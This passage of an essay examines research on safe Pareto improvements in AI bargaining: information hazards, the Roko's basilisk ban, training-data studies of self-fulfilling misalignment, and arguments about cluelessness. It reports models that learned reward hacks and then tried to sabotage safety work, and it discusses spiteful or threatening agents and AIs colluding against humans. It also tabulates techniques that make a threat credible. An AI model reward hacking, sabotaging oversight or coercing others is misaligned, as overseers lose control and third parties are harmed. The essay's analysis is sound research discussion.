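A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is dangerous because of its details, but a capable physicist may need only the idea that fission could power a bomb. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to an idea can do harm even if the idea is already public, which he calls an *attention hazard*. Someone who wants to do damage has many options, and a public debate about which ones are worst helps them choose.

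Papers on AI bargaining contain very little that someone could follow as instructions for making a threat. If they help people make threats, they probably do so by suggesting ideas or drawing attention to them.

### What threateners could already read

Most of the basic ideas about threats are over sixty years old. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* came out in 1960. A year earlier, Daniel Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures on coercion in Boston. The Harvard Crimson covered one of them in *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*.

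The best known is Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a lecture from March 1959. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible even though carrying it out is costly:

| Technique | A possible version for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Bind oneself irrevocably | Lock a successor into carrying out the threat |
| Put up a forfeit | Deposit money that is lost if the threatener backs down |
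| Make the victim unsure what would be rational | Hide how much carrying out the threat would cost |
| Appear irrational, or be irrational | Deploy an agent that seems to value winning above survival |

Politicians have used these techniques, but they didn't necessarily learn them from theorists. In a 1972 memo described in History News Network's *Kissinger Memo from 1972*, Henry Kissinger explained that President Nixon wanted adversaries to think the two of them "might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. Ellsberg had described this technique in lectures 13 years earlier, but his own example was Hitler, who had used it long before those lectures.

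The newer work adds three things that a threatener might use. It explains how programs that can read each other's code could make commitments more believable. It points out targets, as when Baumann observed that the most effective threat against people who care most about suffering is to cause suffering. And it describes tricks against parties that use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), such as making only default threats until the target agrees to concede to every surrogate threat.

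None of this would help an ordinary blackmailer much. The tricks against SPIs are useless until somebody adopts an SPI, and the point about code matters only once AI systems can verify each other's code. Baumann's observation is the most worrying of the three because it can be used without new technology.

Publication can also help targets. Bostrom notes that some threats depend on uncertainty, as when a country puts its nuclear forces on high alert so that war might start by accident. Information that removes the uncertainty weakens the threat. A target who has read Ellsberg may also recognise when a threatener is only pretending to be irrational.

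### The ban on Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress a discussion of threats took place on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. In July 2010, a user called Roko argued that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. He thought people who had considered this possibility would be the most likely targets, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

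Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet, but Alice knows his source code. The code makes Bob reward Alice if she left him money and punish her if she didn't, so Alice seems to have a reason to pay. The obvious objection is that once Bob exists, punishing Alice can't change what she did and only wastes resources. Roko relied on a decision theory of Yudkowsky's, under which Bob might punish her anyway because she had predicted his behavior. Most commenters rejected the argument.

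Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He wrote at the time that he wanted to avoid giving future AI systems a motive for blackmail and to spare people nightmares, which Roko said one person had already had. He later said he had never believed Roko's version, but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. Since he saw no benefit in anyone knowing the idea, he thought even a small risk justified removing the post.

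The ban made the idea famous. Other websites picked it up, and *Slate* ran an article on it in 2014. For several years the main source was RationalWiki, whose editors misread Roko's argument as support for Yudkowsky's AI project. LessWrong users couldn't explain on their own site why they had rejected the argument, so many outsiders assumed they believed it.

The ban may have spared some early readers distress, but it failed to contain the idea. This fits Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression often backfires because secrets are alluring. But this is one unusual case, and successful suppression leaves few traces to study. The ban's failure is better evidence against loudly banning an idea that is already public than against quietly deciding not to publish one.

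Yudkowsky's reason for the ban also doesn't apply to most bargaining research. He thought the basilisk had no benefits, whereas a paper on SPIs describes a way to make conflict less harmful.

### Do models imitate what they read about AI?

A language model might learn from stories about misbehaving AI systems that AI systems behave this way. The researcher Alex Turner called this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in 2025. Redwood Research had already asked in a 2024 post, cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), whether developers should remove discussion of misalignment from training data.

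In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and changed only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

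They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios, and held back another 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
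| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about badly behaved AI averaged 2,780 per question, but they raised misaligned choices by only six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaving.

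The researchers next trained all four models to be helpful and safe assistants. When also prompted to behave well, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model first trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But some other ways of adding the same documents left lasting increases in misalignment.

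The models were small and answered simple questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also found that documents about well-behaved AI didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training on bad examples.

Text about a behavior may affect a model more when training also rewards that behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained first on factual documents about reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it properly, and then on tasks where such hacks worked. The models learned to use the hacks, and at about the same point began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

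### What this implies for text about threats

Neither experiment tested threats. Tice and colleagues name topics including deception and seeking power, but not bargaining, and a model that scores well on those topics might still make threats. An AI agent that faithfully serves its owner could threaten a rival because the owner wants it to.

Even if everything published on AI threats came to a million words, or roughly 1.3 million tokens, the main experiment's documents about badly behaved AI would contain about 4,000 times as much text. A few more papers are therefore unlikely to noticeably change how a model behaves by default, though Tice and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger models need proportionally more text to be affected.

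A model can also learn how to do something without becoming more inclined to do it. A few papers might teach a capable model how to exploit an SPI user, and it might use that knowledge if its training rewarded winning negotiations. Given the reward-hacking experiment, the combination of that knowledge and that training is more worrying than the papers alone.

How researchers write about threats may matter too. In many of the documents about well-behaved AI, the AI considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. Tice and colleagues think this is partly why adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. Many examples in the current literature on threats end with the doomsday device going off, but an SPI paper could follow each example of extortion with one in which an AI system considers making the threat and chooses a settlement instead.

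A direct test would need fairly little computing. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when added in the last billion tokens of training as when spread throughout. A full training run took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, so a billion tokens should take around 40. Researchers could train the published models further on documents in which AI systems either make threats or settle disputes, and see how the models negotiate.

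### Why SPIs need publicity

An SPI works only if the other side knows about it. If the business owner's rival has never heard of surrogate goals, she will keep threatening to run hostile advertisements. With a threat, only the threatener has to be informed beforehand, because they can tell the target everything it needs to know.

Secrecy therefore hinders SPIs more than it hinders threats. Suppose half of all parties know about SPIs, half know a new way to make threats, and this knowledge is spread at random. Both sides then know about SPIs in 25% of disputes. If secrecy cuts each group to 10% of all parties, the share of potential threateners who know the new method falls from 50% to 10%, but the share of disputes in which both sides know about SPIs falls from 25% to 1%.

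Publication also makes it easier for parties to settle on the same SPI and for outsiders to find mistakes. Kovařík's public objection about the merchant and the bandits helped inspire foreknowledge independence. Outsiders can't check the unpublished finding that the main argument for SPIs still holds when parties don't commit simultaneously.

But a published paper can't show that a particular agent has a surrogate goal. To show that, the owner has to let counterparts inspect the agent or give them other evidence, and could do either privately. If only a few developers build systems capable of catastrophic threats, researchers could also brief those developers directly. This would avoid some of the attention that publication brings, but it would miss any threatener the researchers hadn't thought of. Publicity also has a drawback, because parties that expect SPIs may bargain harder.

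### What to publish and what to keep back

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current plans, DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies put good SPI material into training data. But the centre will keep its benchmark for SPI research internal by default, because training on it could improve models' conceptual reasoning in general.

These plans are consistent in one sense, because the worry about the benchmark isn't that it would teach models to make threats. But models need good conceptual reasoning to use SPI material well, and in DiGiovanni's experience current models mostly lack it. Companies that followed his suggestion might produce models that use the vocabulary but misapply the ideas. Keeping the benchmark private also has a practical purpose, because some of its tasks require models to reproduce unpublished results, and a model that already had the answers would pass without reasoning.

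DiGiovanni also points out that a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage SPI research, because SPIs are meant to benefit every party. The same reasoning supports publishing descriptions of SPIs, since even a hostile reader could gain by using one as intended. It doesn't support publishing a list of the threats that work best against current models. Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with a surrogate goal, which could produce such a list. Researchers could publish the method and the average losses, and give the successful threats only to the developers who need to fix the problem.

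In a field this small, the researchers who did the work will usually make these decisions. Bostrom notes that scholars tend to favour their own subject, and that people with access to secrets have often used them for their own advancement. As one response, he considers involving less prejudiced outsiders in deciding which research to promote. For bargaining research, these could include people who study extortion among humans, who may be better at judging what a real threatener would find useful.

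## Can anyone tell whether the work reduces suffering on balance?

If AI systems would use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without any help, research on SPIs can't do much good. DiGiovanni concedes that they probably would, though someone might mistakenly make SPIs impossible first. He argues that making SPIs even slightly more likely is worth the effort because a war between AI systems could destroy so much.

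DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld and Sauerberg with another reason, that AI systems might start using SPIs only after the first conflicts break out. His agenda puts less emphasis on this because asking companies to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to make using it a priority. When a reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves, he repeated his case but said he didn't expect it to be very compelling on its own. He had written the agenda for people who already share the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities.

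Small effects could determine whether the research helps on balance. Suppose that 100 disputes between AI systems could turn catastrophic. Even without the research, the parties would use an SPI in 90 of them, which makes those safe. Each of the other ten has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is two. If research brings SPIs to two more disputes, the expected number falls to 1.6. But if the same research leads AI systems to demand more, and the risk in the remaining eight disputes rises from 20% to 25%, the expected number is two again.

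With these figures, the research brings SPIs to a fifth of the disputes that would have gone without one, and making the rest a quarter more dangerous cancels the gain. The same would hold if the parties had used SPIs in only half of all disputes by default. DiGiovanni's concession therefore limits how much the research can matter, but we can't infer from it whether the effect is good or bad.

### When conflict research can change the outcome

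Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) considered several reasons conflict research might be unnecessary. AI systems clever enough to fight a ruinous war might also be clever enough to avoid it. Wars that start from distrust or private information might disappear if the systems could make binding commitments and show each other what they know. But rivals may find it too risky to adopt tools for doing this while still competing for the lead, and some of the necessary checks may take too much computing. The tools also aren't enough when two systems fail to coordinate their demands, or when one of them wants conflict.

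Successful alignment could also make the research unnecessary, because a system that tries to do what its overseers want should consult them before starting a war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), alignment would fail to prevent conflict only if the system was bad at cooperating or misunderstood what its overseers wanted from a negotiation, and consulting them didn't correct the problem. Consultation might fail if, for instance, a disaster had cut the system off from its overseers or the system had gradually distorted their preferences.

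The research could still matter if alignment fails, since a misaligned system that fights might cause outcomes worse than extinction. If developers train several AI systems together and keep whichever scores highest, a system can win by lowering the others' scores, so the training may produce spite. Developers can remove that incentive without knowing what goals the systems will end up with. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think such crude changes are more likely to still work in a misaligned system than detailed instructions about bargaining. That is a problem for SPI research if it relies on developers teaching systems to bargain in a particular way, though a misaligned system might adopt an SPI for its own benefit.

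They also consider leaving the research to aligned AI assistants, which could do it much faster. They conclude that people should put off questions that can wait and focus on preventing early, irreversible mistakes. DiGiovanni's agenda now proposes something similar. They expect most disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely each kind of war is and how well each intervention works. Better cooperation between AI systems could also help them collude against humans. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni leave that out of their analysis but say an overall assessment should include it.

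These quantities would be easier to estimate with a list of situations in which SPIs are supposed to help. In 2026, Kovařík, who raised the objection about the merchant and the bandits, suggested that the agenda list example scenarios in which SPIs should help if most of the planned research had already succeeded. He had thought about SPIs a lot but always ended up working on other things because he couldn't find a good enough way to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important, but he wasn't sure what Kovařík had in mind and asked for a quick example. Kovařík gave an exaggerated, invented one that had nothing to do with SPIs.

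The scenarios DiGiovanni plans to collect are about how AI systems or developers might lose the option to use an SPI. Kovařík's list would instead let a reader ask, for each dispute, who the parties are, whether they would have found an SPI anyway, and who gets hurt if they don't. Without those details, the 90% and the 20% in the example above are only guesses.

### Better for the bargainers, or less suffering?

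An SPI must leave each party at least as well off by that party's own preferences. Someone who wants to reduce suffering also has to ask who would have suffered, and why.

SPIs look most useful against threats to cause suffering. Suppose one AI system threatens to create a million suffering minds unless another hands over its computing power. If a surrogate goal deflects the threat, nobody suffers when the second system refuses. In a 2024 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between AI systems, which is the kind of harm SPIs are meant to prevent.

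Spite is different because the harm is part of what the attacker wants. Suppose system A values whatever it gets of a 100-unit resource, minus whatever B gets. A's best possible division, in which it gets everything, is worth 100 to it. A war that leaves A with 20 and in which B loses 90 is worth 20 + 90 = 110 to A. A prefers this war to any division of the resource, so a safe Pareto improvement can't replace the war with a division that A likes better. A surrogate goal might help if A wants to frustrate whatever B's agent cares about and would be satisfied with burning money, but it won't help if A wants the people behind B to suffer.

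Indifferent systems can cause suffering without any dispute at all. Imagine two AI systems that run experiments in which sentient beings suffer as a by-product, at a rate of 0.1 units of suffering for each unit of computing power. They have 100 units of computing power between them. A war would cause 5 units of suffering and destroy 80 units of computing power, leaving 20 for experiments:

| | Suffering from the war | Suffering from experiments | Total |
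|---|---|---|---|
| War | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| SPI that prevents all the damage | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both systems prefer the SPI, but total suffering rises. If the war itself caused more than 8 units of suffering, the SPI would reduce the total. Which case is more realistic depends on what AI systems do in peacetime, which bargaining theory doesn't cover. Simulating a war might also create new victims, if an accurate simulation needs simulated soldiers detailed enough to suffer.

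A settlement can also be bad for outsiders even when both sides are happy with it. Suppose two food companies' AI agents are fighting over a contract to supply cheap chicken, and they agree to split it. Both companies save on legal fees, but the chickens are kept in the same cages as they would have been without the deal.

How much SPIs could reduce suffering therefore depends on how much of it would come from threats. If threats account for 10% of all expected future suffering, deflecting nine tenths of them lowers the total by 9%, which a 10% increase in suffering from all other sources would cancel. If threats account for most of the total, SPIs could be among the best things anyone can work on. The centre has also published research on making AI systems less spiteful, which addresses a cause of suffering that deflecting threats mostly doesn't.

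### When the numbers give no verdict

Estimating the total effect of bargaining research means adding up the harm it deflects, the extra demands and hasty commitments it might encourage, its effects on how models behave, and what the surviving AI systems do afterwards. Several of these could be enormous. Researchers can run war games with current models, but they get no feedback on the outcomes that matter most, such as whether a paper prevented or caused a war between AI systems that don't exist yet.

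The usual advice is to estimate probabilities anyway. Suppose the research will either reduce suffering by 6 units or increase it by 4. If the chance that it helps is 50%, the expected effect is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, so the research is worth doing. If the chance is 35%, the expected effect is −0.5. Someone who has no good reason to pick 50% over 35% can use an *imprecise probability*, which is a range instead of a single number. Suppose the evidence rules out only chances below 20% and above 90%:

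| Chance that the research helps | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = +5 |

The expected effect ranges from −2 to +5, which doesn't show whether the work reduces suffering on balance. The midpoint is +1.5, but it is at least as arbitrary as the ends of the range, which were rough judgements.

This differs from a tie. If doing the research and leaving it alone were exactly equally good, any small extra benefit would decide between them. Here, a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.5 only moves the range to −1.5 to +5.5, so there is still no verdict.

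Some comparisons are still possible despite this imprecision. Suppose a more careful version of the research, with the most useful threats left out of the published papers, is 0.5 better than the original whatever the chance of success. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the careful version is still the better choice. A person could know this without knowing whether either version is better than doing no research. The safeguards would then be worth adopting even if that question has no answer, provided they don't have large unknown effects of their own.

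### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni, who leads the centre's work on SPIs, has also argued that nobody can make this kind of comparison. Two months after publishing his agenda, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarised an argument about *unawareness*. Some possible outcomes never occur to us. Others do, but only in broad terms. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers so many different futures that nobody can say precisely how good or bad it would be. His argument has three premises:

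1. To prefer one action to another because of its total effects on everyone, we need a reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If we understand the consequences only coarsely enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for any two actions.

It follows that nobody is justified on those grounds in preferring any action, including SPI research, to any other. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up every consequence, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

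In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) compares actions by their "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is a range of expected values, one for each plausible way of filling in what we don't know. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them, as the careful version of the research did above. DiGiovanni applied this method to a piece of AI safety work and found that the work was good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others.

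The argument depends mostly on the third premise. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our intuitions when we understand how something works and have a record of succeeding at similar things. He thinks we have neither when it comes to the impartial good. People who try to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. They may also mainly notice the possibilities they find interesting, so the ones they have missed could be quite different.

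SPI research has had reversals too. A merchant's gain from disarming bandits can disappear if the bandits anticipate it, and a fallback meant to protect a party from conflict can encourage its counterpart to hold out for more. Kovařík and Finnveden found these problems, but only a handful of researchers work in the field, and more would probably find others. Both discoveries led to proposed fixes, though, so new problems don't always make the work less promising.

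DiGiovanni lists many objections, and several would rescue a verdict on bargaining research if they succeeded.

One argument is that unknown effects should cancel out because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing their direction doesn't make the good and bad effects exactly equal. If researchers discovered an unexpected danger in SPIs, they should also change their minds about what else they might be missing, and they could no longer assume that the unknown effects balance out.

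Another argument is that informed intuitions are at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to favour one side. DiGiovanni thinks there is only weak evidence for this, mostly from forecasts of near-term events. He also thinks people are biased in which possibilities they notice, which counts against relying on their intuitions, and he doesn't see a non-arbitrary way to weigh these biases against the evidence.

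A third objection is that someone who can't rank their options can accept a series of trades, each of which seems permissible, and end up worse off than they started. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those already turned down. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his first premise.

Critics have also argued that people decide what to eat and which job to take without knowing every consequence, so unawareness can't always be a reason to suspend judgment. DiGiovanni replies that it becomes one when the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear when our understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. It accepts that our understanding may usually be too coarse for "promoting the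 impartial good", but denies that this must be so in every conceivable case.

Where that line falls matters a great deal for bargaining research. An experiment could answer the narrow question of whether a surrogate goal leads a rival to burn money instead of buying hostile advertisements. Whether a decade of SPI research reduces suffering across the whole future is a much broader question. DiGiovanni says he feels relatively confused about the first premise and part of the second, and he asks critics to concentrate on those.

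### Setting aside what nobody can judge

In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé try to develop a theory of *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding on the basis of the rest. People ordinarily do this without a theory. For example, someone who gives a patient a painkiller doesn't worry that the patient's great-grandchildren might start a war.

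Bracketing has two proposed versions. In *bottom-up bracketing*, we consider each person an action might affect, set aside those for whom we can't tell which option is best, and decide by the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, we look for the largest groups for which we can tell which option is best, even if we can't tell for each member.

An example with three people shows the difference. An action will benefit either Ann or Ben by 10 and harm the other by 5, and we have no idea which of them will benefit. It will also harm Carl by 1.

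| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann benefits | +10 | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| If Ben benefits | −5 | +10 | −1 | +4 |

Bottom-up bracketing sets Ann and Ben aside, because the expected effect on each could be anywhere from −5 to +10. That leaves only Carl, who loses, so the method recommends against the action, even though the action improves the total by 4 whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues accept that bottom-up bracketing can rank an option below one that turns out worse in every possible case. Top-down bracketing avoids this, because we know the three people together gain.

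Both versions of bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because they may set aside different people in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues treat this as the main objection. They respond that someone who extends bracketing in a natural way to a series of decisions can still avoid trades that together leave them worse off.

They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. That counts against SPI research if its benefits would come mostly in wars between future AI systems. Under bottom-up bracketing, we would ignore each possible victim whose prospects we can't judge. Under top-down bracketing, we could still count the victims as a group, but only if we knew that the research helps them overall, which is in dispute. Some benefits might arrive soon enough to count under bracketing, for example if AI agents begin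 to bargain for businesses in the next few years and surrogate goals visibly reduce the harm to those businesses.

### What defenders of the research would need to show

SPI researchers can point to features that make SPIs look safer than most ways of reducing conflict. The most important is that, as DiGiovanni argues, the parties keep making the same demands. This holds in practice only if the prospect of an SPI doesn't change anyone's starting strategy, including the strategies that developers give their systems. Even then, it only protects against an SPI backfiring by changing demands, not against effects on bystanders or changes in how a model behaves outside bargaining. For example, an SPI could leave every demand unchanged and still prevent a war between two systems indifferent to suffering, when that war would have limited how much suffering they caused.

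A second defence is that the current plan mostly keeps options open, which should be less risky than changing how AI systems behave. If the people or AI systems who later decide whether to use SPIs can find out whether SPIs would help, they will use them in the good case, for a gain of 6 on the earlier figures, and not in the bad case. The expected gain then ranges from 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so keeping the option open is worthwhile at every probability in the range, as long as any loss from doing so is less than 1.2.

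But if they can't tell the two cases apart and use SPIs anyway, the range is −2 to +5 again. They must also want to reduce suffering, and the option must not do harm just by existing. For instance, an exception that lets an AI system change its own values might allow changes nobody wanted. DiGiovanni also worries that efforts to prevent hasty commitments could delay commitments that would have made SPIs easier to use. In his writing on unawareness, he lists research and attempts to prevent bad lock-in among the strategies that people call robust without a clear reason.

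Finally, stopping the research has unknown effects too. AI systems might make the mistakes that SPI research would have prevented. This is a good answer to anyone who treats stopping as the safe default, but it isn't a reason to continue. If neither option is better than the other on total consequences, then those consequences give us no reason to prefer continuing. When people say that we have to choose something, DiGiovanni similarly replies that this doesn't give us a reason to favour either option. To support the research, a defender would have to show that the unknown effects of stopping are worse than those of continuing.

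### What a donor could do

A charity that treats people in pain now can ask patients how much pain they are in, compare treated patients with similar people who weren't treated, and drop a treatment that fails. A donor to SPI research can count papers and people trained, but has no comparable measure of suffering prevented. But the charity can measure only the direct effects of treatment. Treating patients also changes what they earn, eat and do, and who is born later, and nobody can add up those consequences either. By DiGiovanni's argument, the total effects of pain relief are as impossible to rank as those of SPI research.

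What a donor should do depends on how they treat those unmeasured effects:

| The donor's view | What follows |
|---|---|
| A best guess about total consequences is good enough | Fund SPI research if it still looks better than the alternatives after counting every known way it could backfire |
| Effects we are clueless about should be set aside | Fund relief of present suffering, or SPI work whose benefits will show up soon |
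| Some cautious steps are justified despite unawareness | Save the money until more is known, or fund tests of whether SPIs backfire |
| Total consequences can't rank the options | Choose on other grounds, such as compassion, honesty or duties to particular people |

A donor in the first row still has to decide what the money would change. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk said it planned to run a four-week online course on SPIs in August and to hire researchers. It called SPIs "one of the most robust levers against catastrophic AI conflict". That may be right compared with other ways of preventing such conflict, but the donor also needs a view on how much suffering comes from conflict and whether more researchers will find the flaws in SPIs before companies start to use them.

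A donor in the last row can still fund the research. DiGiovanni thinks they should be open about the reason, which may be that they have no idea whether their ideal self would approve, but nobody has offered a better option. He expects people who admit this to themselves to be more willing to change course if a better option appears.
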